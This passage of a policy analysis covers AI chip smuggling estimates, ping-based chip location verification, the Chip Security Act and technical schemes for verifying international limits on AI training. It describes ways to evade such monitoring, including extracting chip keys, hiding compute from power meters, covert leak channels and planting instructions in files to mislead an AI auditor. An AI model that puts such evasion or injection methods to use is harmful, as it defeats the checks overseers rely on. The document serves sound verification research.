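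Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), an article by Carlo Caro for Fortune. The remaining dispute is about how much smuggling there is.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) built a probabilistic model from press reports and sellers' advertisements that allowed for some of them being false. The advertisements implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is based on indictments and investigative journalism. Tavenner cites another, unattributed estimate of over 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025, and compares this to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

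| Estimate | Period | Unit | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Chips | About 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Cited by Tavenner | 2024–2025 | Chips | Over 450,000 | Not given |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's figures are not directly comparable with the others, since one of Nvidia's newer chips counts as more than one H100. All such estimates also face the same difficulty, which is that researchers can only count diversions that somebody has discovered. In its simplest form, the calculation is

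total smuggled = documented diversions ÷ share of diversions that come to light

Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. If half of all smuggling has been detected, the total is about 600,000, and if only a tenth has, it is 3 million. Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of smuggling is undetected. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that investigators and journalists have found a little under half of the smuggled computing power, and the top of its range implies about a fifth.

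The policy consequences differ widely across that range. Epoch AI estimates that documented diversions equal about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself, which implies that legal purchases and domestic production total about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of China's total compute at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end.

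Customs records can point to smuggling even when no one is caught. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such mismatches can have innocent causes, and the method covers only one route. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal that moved more than 8,000 smuggled chips worth $300 million to Russia, or about $37,500 each. At that price, the $3.2 billion Malaysian gap would equal about 85,000 chips.

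The United States can subpoena companies, search trade data and ask friendly governments for help, and Nvidia is an American firm. Even so, the high end of the best available estimate is more than five times the low end. An inspectorate counting a rival's chips without these advantages would probably do worse.

### Locating a chip by timing a signal

American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments, according to a Reuters story cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in a crate can expose one smuggling route, but it can't show where the chips go after someone unpacks them. Ping-based location verification would let officials check a chip's location at any time while it is online.

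1. The manufacturer stores a secret digital key on the chip and records a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but cannot forge them.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Since the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
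5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.
6. Servers in other places do the same, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where their circles overlap.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the conversion is

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

If a reply takes 8 ms, the signal has spent at most 4 ms travelling each way, so the chip is within 800 km. It is probably much closer, because cables seldom run straight, the network takes time to pass on the message, and the chip takes time to sign it. These delays can only make the chip look further away than it is.

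Suppose the server is in Singapore. Hainan, in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least about 20 ms. A chip that replies in 8 ms therefore cannot be in China. If the reply takes 25 ms, the chip could be in China or in Malaysia on a congested network, so the delay only gives officials a reason to look again.

The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so an 8 ms reply to a server there would not show that a chip was outside China, and officials would need a reply of about 1 ms. The 800 km limit also assumes that the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with a chain of microwave relays could extend the limit to 1,200 km, which is still less than the distance from Singapore to Hainan.

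IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that locating chips by timing signals is much less precise than GPS but much harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. It suggests that manufacturers could soon add this feature cheaply through software alone.

A quick reply proves only that something holding the chip's key is nearby. Someone with physical access might extract the key, leave it on an ordinary computer in Singapore and move the chip to China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel try to fix this weakness by recognising each chip from small quirks in its hardware. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. A disconnected chip sends no reply, so officials would have to send an inspector or treat prolonged silence as suspicious.

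A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in a Singapore server could be working for an American cloud company or for an intermediary with ties to China. A Chinese firm that rents chips abroad, as Megaspeed's customers did, would pass every location check. Officials would need evidence about customers and workloads to enforce the November 2026 rule or a cap on training runs.

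### What CSET found about cost

In CSET's 2026 study *Tracking AI Chips*, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five ways of locating chips: sending an inspector, having the owner mail chips in for inspection, inspecting by video, using inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation can use GPS, the networks a chip connects to, or the timing of pings.

They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. The study recommends that BIS at first let companies choose any method that meets all four.

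The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what the checks would cost and how many diverted chips they would detect in each. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is plausible, because an inspector has to travel to a site again for each new check, whereas another ping costs almost nothing once the software is in place. However, simulations cannot show how smugglers would adapt, and Feldgoise says that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra trouble would deter. He also says that pings have serious limitations, and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results.

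### The Chip Security Act

A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the version he introduced required controlled chips to include a "chip security mechanism" before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser text in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). It gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the Act becomes law to require a mechanism that can reliably show, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism can be software, hardware or physical security. Facility inspections, company attestations and ping signals are all options, according to Newsroom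 America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These would produce very different evidence, since a company's attestation is much weaker evidence than a timed signal.

Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the "periodic" audits the text calls for need not be unannounced, so owners could prepare for them. Advance notice matters less here than in a weapons inspection, because export-control inspectors are trying to confirm that chips are where they should be. A smuggler who had already sent the chips to China would have to bring them back or fill the racks with convincing dummies. Short notice would be essential under a treaty that capped the number of chips, because inspectors would be searching for prohibited chips.

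The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account, so public evidence of feasibility comes more from the work of IAPS and CSET.

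Customers' trust in American chips is a harder problem. In the summer of 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). A ping carries only a random number and a signature, so it reveals a chip's rough location but nothing about what the chip is computing. A foreign buyer would still have to trust that the software did nothing else. Rivals using pings under a treaty would need a way to inspect that software together, because neither could accept a system that only the other controlled.

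The Chip Security Act reached its final stage in Congress as part of the annual defence bill, which the House first passed on 22 July 2026. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed. The Business Times reported on 9 December that the House's final version contained the Act and two related bills. One of the related bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet held the final votes, but the newspaper reported that it was on track to pass all three bills within days.

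### Whether denial helps a later agreement

Supporters argue that the controls gain time and give Washington something to trade. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* supports the first claim. American restrictions on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for China to mass-produce chips, and the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, although they can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost. During those years, the United States could offer access to chips in return for limits on how both sides use them.

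Critics reply that export controls push China to learn to do without American suppliers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that more efficient algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. This dispute matters for arms control because, while supply stays concentrated, a few companies' sales records show roughly how many advanced chips exist. If China made its own in large numbers, those records would cover only part of the world's stock, and American firms would not have the keys needed to ping the Chinese chips.

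The H200 sales partly test the critics' argument. If denying China chips drives it to build its own, selling to it again should reduce that effort. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that the sales help Chinese firms train advanced models in the short term but do not appear to have changed China's push for its own chips. The Chinese government had not even approved large-scale imports, which left about 600,000 H200s sitting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Crawford (2026) in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*. Those chips have nearly as much processing power as all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's median estimate.

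So selling American chips to China does not seem to make it dependent on them, at least not quickly. Access to chips may also be less useful in a negotiation than the smuggling suggests, because although Chinese companies want the chips badly enough to break the law, the government that would sign an agreement is wary of relying on them. The controls may still have contributed to that wariness. A country that has lost its supply once has good reason to build its own, even after the supplier eases its restrictions, and the evidence from 2026 cannot show what Beijing would have done without the 2022 controls.

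Denying China chips also affects how much each side wants a deal. An equal cap on training would restrict the leader more than the follower, so a cap might appeal to China most while it is short of chips. The United States has the most to offer then, but a long lead gives it less reason to accept limits on itself. By the time the lead has shrunk enough for the United States to want a deal, Chinese factories may be making enough chips to reduce the value of the American offer.

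The controls have also created a stock of smuggled chips that their owners have good reason to hide. Even 290,000 H100-equivalents, the low end of Epoch AI's range, could in principle complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about ten days. In practice, the chips are scattered among many owners who could not easily combine them. These owners are unlikely to declare illegally bought chips to inspectors if the evidence might reach American prosecutors, so an agreement that required China to declare all its chips might have to include an amnesty for the smuggled ones.

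## Verifying declared training runs between rivals

A limit agreed with China would need evidence that both governments accept, which American customs records and subpoenas would not supply. In a reference case published in August 2026, Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, examines what that evidence would involve. In this case, the United States and China announce in advance every training run above a set amount of compute on specified chips. A run above the threshold breaks the agreement unless its owner has declared it and lets the other side monitor it. The agreement gives each country warning of the other's runs but does not cap their size, so it works only if both expect any small lead to be temporary.

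Both governments would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical secretariat would receive narrow extracts from these records, compare them with lists of chips, and ask for managed access where the two did not match. The governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

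A party could cheat by misdescribing a declared run, carrying out an undeclared run on chips that the secretariat knows about, or building a secret data centre. Auditors might detect the first two because they leave traces in buildings that inspectors can visit. Finding a secret data centre is closer to intelligence work than to auditing.

### From a list of chips to a training record

Much of the work on such audits goes back to a scheme in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The scheme starts with an inventory of chips, because inspectors can draw a random sample only if they know which chips exist and who owns them. An agreement also has to specify which types of chip it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether someone could use the graphics cards in home computers to break an agreement.

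Shavit's scheme then works as follows.

1. At random moments the firmware, the control software built into the chip, briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory.
2. The firmware turns the copy into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data change but does not reveal them.
3. The chip stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The operator keeps the full copy.
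4. The operator also keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings, and weights saved along the way, known as checkpoints.
5. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering, read the hashes and ask for the transcript that explains each one.
6. The two sides check together that the transcript leads to those weights.

The random timing stops the operator from swapping in innocent weights just before a copy. Training with the same data, settings and random seed produces almost the same weights each time, and the part of a model on one chip has millions or billions of values. So it should be very hard to invent an innocent transcript that ends in exactly those values. Shavit calls this plausible but does not prove it. If this is true, the operator has to account for the whole run, including how much compute it used, to explain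 a single hash from one chip.

The firmware has to know where the weights are in memory, which varies between programs. Data-centre chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew no straightforward way to distinguish such work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Whoever writes the firmware could also leave a way to turn the logging off, so Beijing would worry about American firmware and Washington about Chinese chips.

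### Re-running a sample of the work

Repeating a whole training run to check a transcript would take as much computing power as the original. Auditors can instead rerun the training steps between selected pairs of checkpoints and compare each result with the later checkpoint.

Exact comparison is difficult because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a large cluster does not always keep the same order. If auditors accept near matches, a cheat has room to hide a different calculation. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, Cankaya argues that exact replay is possible. The operator would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how the chips divided the work, the software versions,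 and how many requests the chips processed together at each step. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding of Qwen3 4B, a small model with about 4 billion weights, in a simulation that is not yet efficient.

Spot checks catch large lies better than small ones. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 stretches and the operator has falsified ten. Re-running 300 at random exposes at least one false stretch about 97% of the time. If the operator has falsified only one, the chance is 30%. One false stretch could hide some training on forbidden data but not much compute, so re-running works better for checking a compute threshold than a rule about content.

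### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a violation, and checking any of those chips exposes it. The chance that *n* random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the work breaks the rules, 300 checks have a 95.1% chance of catching at least one violation. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of Cankaya's design, gives the rule of thumb that after *n* clean checks, inspectors can be 95% sure that less than 3/*n* of the work breaks the rules.

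The number of checks depends on the fraction, not the size of the stock, so a larger stock doesn't need more checks for the same fraction. But 1% of a large stock is a lot of chips. The table assumes a million H100s working at 40% of full speed, so 1% would be 10,000 chips.

| Share of chips in the violation | Number of chips | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Time these chips need for 10^25 FLOP |
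|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 | 3 days |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 29 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 289 days |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 | 8 years |

With 300 checks, inspectors could miss a secret training run of 10^25 FLOP that takes a little over a month. They would need about 3,000 checks to rule out a run of that size that takes less than nine months, and twice as many if a check identified a chip used in the run only half the time.

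Shavit's own formula allows for chips that have nothing incriminating in their logs. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. For a run that lasts a year, the number of checks a year is then

log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − 0.95 × share of chips in the run)

where *p* is the chance of detection that the inspectors want. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 4,000 H100s at full speed for a year. Among 100,000 chips, 60 checks a year would catch it with a probability of 90%, and among ten million it would take about 6,000. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, needs only ten H100s for a year, and finding those among 100,000 would take 24,300 checks. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips worldwide, assuming each chip was three times as fast as an H100 and each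 inspector checked 1,000 a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The scheme's guarantee is weaker than it may appear from these numbers. Snapshots taken before a run passes the threshold cannot show that the run went over it, so the guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold. Detection may also come up to a month after the run ends, by which time the operator may have copied the model. To address these limits, Shavit proposes looking for runs a fraction of the size and sampling continuously. Searching for runs a tenth as large would raise the number of checks from 60 to about 600, which still looks feasible.

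### Six layers of evidence

Shavit's scheme depends heavily on what happens inside the chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues also propose using evidence from outside it. Their 2025 working paper for the American research organisation RAND, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describes six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone.

| Layer | What it could catch | What it assumes | Readiness in 2025 |
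|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | False or missing records of what the chip ran | Both sides trust the chip's design, factory and firmware | Some features common, but treaty use needs research and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Data traffic that the declared work does not explain | Relevant traffic passes through devices that both sides have vetted | Could fit existing chips; strongest versions need new hardware |
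| Power meters and other analogue sensors | Computing beyond the declared total | Auditors can re-run declared work and predict its physical traces | Could fit existing chips; analysis and secure enclosures unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Someone is willing and able to report | Ready to start |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictory accounts | Accomplices cannot all lie convincingly | Simple and with precedents |
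| National intelligence | Any violation within an agency's reach | Others believe the agency's findings | Already in use |

Baker and colleagues expect that, until research has advanced substantially, a determined state could get around the three technical layers. Combining layers helps. Two independent layers that each catch 70% of violations would together catch 91%, but real layers partly depend on each other. For example, a power meter is much more useful if auditors can also re-run the declared work, so a flaw in re-running would weaken both kinds of evidence.

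### Power meters and network taps

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power supply might seem to show how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this idea on Nvidia A100 chips, assuming an operator who is trying to hide work. They calculated β, the largest amount of hidden computing that the readings cannot exclude, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared type of arithmetic. If energy is the limiting factor and the chip's overheads are fixed,

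β = *h* × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Here *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. Suppose that *h* is 0.5, that a declared operation could honestly use between 1 and 1.6 units of energy, and that a hidden one could use as little as 0.6. Then β is 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5, so the operator can hide as much work as it declares. The hidden work also has to fit into the chip's spare time, which sets a second limit.

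Kimpson and colleagues found a worst-case β of 1.16. It can exceed 1 because a chip handles some types of arithmetic faster than the declared type. One schedule designed to evade the meter achieved a β of at least 0.41. With the tightest set of extra checks, including re-running the declared work, β fell to 0.059. If that also held for 100,000 H100s, the unexplained 6% could in the worst case be enough to complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about 20 days. Power meters are therefore a useful supplement, but they cannot enforce a threshold of that size on their own.

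Cankaya proposes monitoring network traffic instead. The operator groups chips into units of a few hundred, and each unit's only outside connection passes through a tap. The tap hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the other country. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two fused glass fibres, gives the operator an identical copy of whatever leaves the tap, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that no secrets went with them.

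The inspecting country later chooses hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into a sealed room in its own data centre. The room contains three small computer clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspecting country and one by a third party. The clusters re-run the work separately and release a verdict only if their results match. This way, the two countries don't have to trust each other's chips, only glass, wiring and enclosures that both can inspect. Cankaya chose this approach because nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides would trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

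*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a tap of this kind for the link between a cluster and the outside world. Processors from both sides check each other's hashes. The tap supplies raw evidence of how the cluster was used, which auditors must then interpret.

The network design depends on physical security. Cameras and sensors would record who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, guards of different backgrounds would watch each other, and inspectors would send randomly chosen splitters to a laboratory. Radio waves and power lines can also carry secret signals. Cankaya thinks keeping these below a kilobit a second is much more achievable than stopping them completely. At that rate, smuggling out a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years. But the same rate allows about 10 megabytes a day, which is plenty for written answers,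 so the leak matters more for a rule on how a state uses its models than for a limit on training.

Some of the parts already exist, but nobody has yet built the whole system. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to tap and timestamp traffic on its network. Cankaya's target is a system that operators could install within months for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The engineering firm Amodo Design is testing whether passive splitters work at the speeds of AI data centres. It has also begun experiments in wiping a machine's memory and proving that nothing remains. Cankaya estimates that wiping a unit's working memory would take tens of minutes and wiping its disks would take hours.

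Training is harder to tap than inference, because the chips exchange far more data as they update the weights. The monitored perimeter might have to enclose the entire cluster, or the taps would have to sample very fast internal links.

### What chips and proofs can attest

Attestation could let a developer show that a run stayed below a compute threshold without revealing the model. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that signs a description of the code it has loaded. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers Nvidia's H100 the most relevant product so far because the sealed area is on the AI chip itself, but concludes that governments could not rely on it without more research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its report on verification mechanisms warns that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state. Shavit also assumed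 that a chip might not withstand anyone with unlimited physical access to it, and added inspections to the proposed scheme because most such attacks leave visible damage.

Cloud companies offer little of this commercially. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google sells virtual machines with attestation but does not offer attestation to customers who use its Gemini models through its cloud interface. Amazon's Bedrock service does not offer it either.

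Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), a more ambitious idea, would put a secure processor beside each AI chip to check the chip's traffic against rules that the parties could later update. Baker and colleagues group FlexHEGs with network taps. Because such a device might also be able to switch chips off, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

Cryptography could remove any need to trust hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove a particular model produced an output, that every training step used the declared data and weights, or that training had some narrower property. Computing time is the main obstacle. Cankaya cites a system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had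 processed 2,048 tokens, or word fragments. Three hundred such proofs a day would occupy about three chips full-time, which is practical for spot checks, although the largest models are many times bigger.

The *Sable* system (2026) produces proofs that an auditor can check in 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, however, so a company that used them for a secret model would in effect publish it. A second system, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), hides the weights and proves that a trained model reaches a claimed score on public text. This establishes how good the model is but not how much compute went into it. A proof also covers only the calculation that the operator chose to declare, so inspectors would still need other evidence about what the chips did the rest of the time.

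### When training consists of running the model

To detect training, inspectors could once have looked for thousands of chips constantly exchanging updates, because inference ran on small groups of chips with little traffic between groups. Reinforcement learning, now a large part of how developers improve their models, blurs this difference. The model generates many attempts at a problem, and the developer scores them and adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, which can take up most of the computation and run on the same small groups of chips that serve customers.

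A threshold that counted only weight updates would therefore miss much of the compute. If a run of 10^26 FLOP uses 80% of its compute to generate attempts, its updates total only 2 × 10^25 FLOP. An agreement could count the attempts too, but whether inference is part of training may depend on what the developer does with the output later. A company could save an answer generated for a customer and train on it the following month, and no sensor can detect that in advance.

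Changes in the weights are a better clue. Shavit notes that inspectors could also take snapshots during inference, and if the hashes matched the same model for months, they would know that the chips had not received a new model. But weights also change regularly on chips that generate attempts for reinforcement learning and on chips that run a frequently updated product.

Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI inspector built on Anthropic's model Claude used data on chips' power, memory, clock speed and temperature to judge whether they were training a model or running one (inference), and how large the model was. Kimpson and colleagues cite evidence that such classifiers lose accuracy when the operator disguises the work. Cankaya considers the ratio of training to inference too coarse a measure and wants a record that can identify every pass through a model.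 Such a record would make it possible to trace outputs into later training, but would require recording far more of what a company does.

Distributed training could make verification easier or harder. In some newer methods, groups of chips train separately and only occasionally combine their results. *If you can't trust then verify* speculates that auditors could re-run one group's work instead of the whole data centre's. But the same methods would also make it easier to spread a secret run across several sites.

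### Inspectors, informants and spies

A large training run needs many people, and some of them may report violations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its conference papers says whistleblower protection is easy to implement because it requires no technical research. In one of those papers, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher says some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

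The sampling formula gives a rough idea of how much informants could help. If 200 people know of a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. These figures are probably too high for a government that picks loyal staff and punishes informants, because each person would be much less likely to report.

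Arms-control researchers at Uppsala University (2026) suggest relying mainly on continuous monitoring and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. That would use scarce inspectors well, but it would miss any violation the monitors did not flag, so some random visits would still be necessary.

### How better monitoring becomes better spying

Daley mainly argues that improving the monitors can make an agreement harder to reach. Software that spots a forbidden run can also be used to infer other things from the same data. A series of attestations may reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and records of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications, this data could show how quickly a rival could mobilise its computing for a crisis. Hosts also have to consider what future AI systems might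 extract from data an inspectorate has stored.

He describes a feedback loop. A host that fears such inferences restricts the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians and officials who must consent to the agreement cite that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes the host more afraid of spying. Progress in algorithms speeds up the cycle because the monitors have to keep adjusting what they look for.

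An agreement can survive this loop. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers both the openness needed to deter cheating and the openness the host can safely allow. Suppose inspectors need 40 units of data and the host can safely give 50. If better software lets inspectors manage with 30, a deal is still possible if the host can safely give 35, but not if it can safely give only 25. Daley shows that the safe amount could fall faster than the amount needed, but not that it will. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic that new tools can make agreements credible without exposing state or company secrets.

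Under his warning bargain, two countries announce every large training run, so they have already agreed to reveal some of these secrets, including when the runs take place. They should worry more about each other inferring things the agreement does not cover, such as which data centres do military work and where the bottlenecks are.

### Filtering, testing and responding

Daley's first remedy is to make monitoring "filterable", meaning that evidence of compliance can be technically separated from everything else and the host can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent research that measured and reduced leaks of unnecessary information in six limited verification tasks, but says it does not show that filtering would work across a whole agreement with a hostile state.

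An experiment at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, gives a better idea of what filtering can do. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) put an AI auditor in a trusted execution environment, where it could read private files but answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". He tried it on the code behind 21 computer science papers, asking about five properties, such as whether the code implemented the system the paper described. With four possible answers, each reply carries at most two bits of information, so 40 questions can reveal no more than 80 bits.

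At that rate, extracting a model with a trillion two-byte weights would take 200 billion sessions. The limit protects models and code much better than it protects strategic facts, which worry Daley most. A session every day for a year could reveal about 3,650 bytes, or roughly 600 words of text, and a single bit is enough to reveal whether a cluster does military work. The host can also try to mislead the auditor by planting instructions in its files. Rowstron's system does not prevent this, but it keeps a signed record that could expose it later.

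His second remedy is to test doubts about verification under rules agreed beforehand, with disclosed funding, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. A jointly trusted panel would handle methods too sensitive to publish. This would help with results like those of the power-meter study, from which an opponent of a treaty could correctly cite the β of 1.16 and a supporter the β of 0.059. If the parties had already agreed which checks would be in place, they would at least know which number applies.

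Tests would also have to measure false alarms. If one in 10,000 checks of honest declarations fails for technical reasons and inspectors make 1,000 such checks a day, they will get a false alarm about every ten days. Cankaya warns that treating each one as cheating would quickly destroy an agreement, while dismissing them all would give cheats an excuse. Testing can establish the error rate, but the governments still have to decide how many unexplained failures to tolerate.

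Daley wants joint testing before any negotiation, and this could start as parallel national or unofficial exercises. MIRI, RAND, Rowstron's agency and Amodo Design are all American or British, and China would have little reason to rely on results that its own engineers did not help produce. A shared test site may therefore be more useful at this stage than another improvement to the sensors.

He expects these measures to slow the feedback loop but not break it. He says an agreement also needs a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that increase with the severity of the breach. These could start with more inspections and escalate to suspending access to the other side's market. If a challenge takes a month to settle, 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP before anyone responds.

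## A draft treaty to cap AI training, and the search for undeclared chips

Under Daley's agreement, each country would announce its large training runs but could still carry them out. A draft treaty from November 2025 would ban such runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty's fifteen articles, with a commentary on most of them. All four authors work at MIRI, the Californian institute that also published Cankaya's verification design.

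Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, while the treaty text defines it as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think developers are not on track to control such a system, and say many experts see around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. They want a halt that could last decades, until researchers have a years-long record of solving the problem of control.

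Because nobody can tell in advance whether a training run would produce a superintelligence, the draft treats any unauthorised run above its limits as an attempt to build one.

### What the draft would ban

The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It also prohibits further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that existed before the agreement. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first report its code, data and expected compute, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no permission, and the inspecting body can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

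The draft treaty's upper limit on training, 10^24 FLOP, is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Under the treaty, people could keep running these models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and they call their numbers best guesses.

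The draft also requires any group of connected or neighbouring chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume the chips use 8-bit arithmetic at half of full speed, which gives about 10^15 operations a second per chip. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of full speed, reaching 10^24 would take five years.

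Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their existing owners. Smaller clusters would move to shared sites, and their owners would use them remotely. Each country would update its list of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards.

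The 120-day deadline conflicts with the draft's timetable. According to an appendix, authorities are expected to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and those of 16 to 100 within two years. Most chips are in large clusters, so the delay would affect only a small share of the world's compute. But every government would probably be in breach of the treaty for most of those two years.

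### Research, inspectors and penalties

Developers under a compute cap could still find methods that need less compute, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run across many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this monitoring conceivable. But a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. Scher (2025) called verifying the research limits one of the plan's weak points in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given three months before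 the draft appeared.

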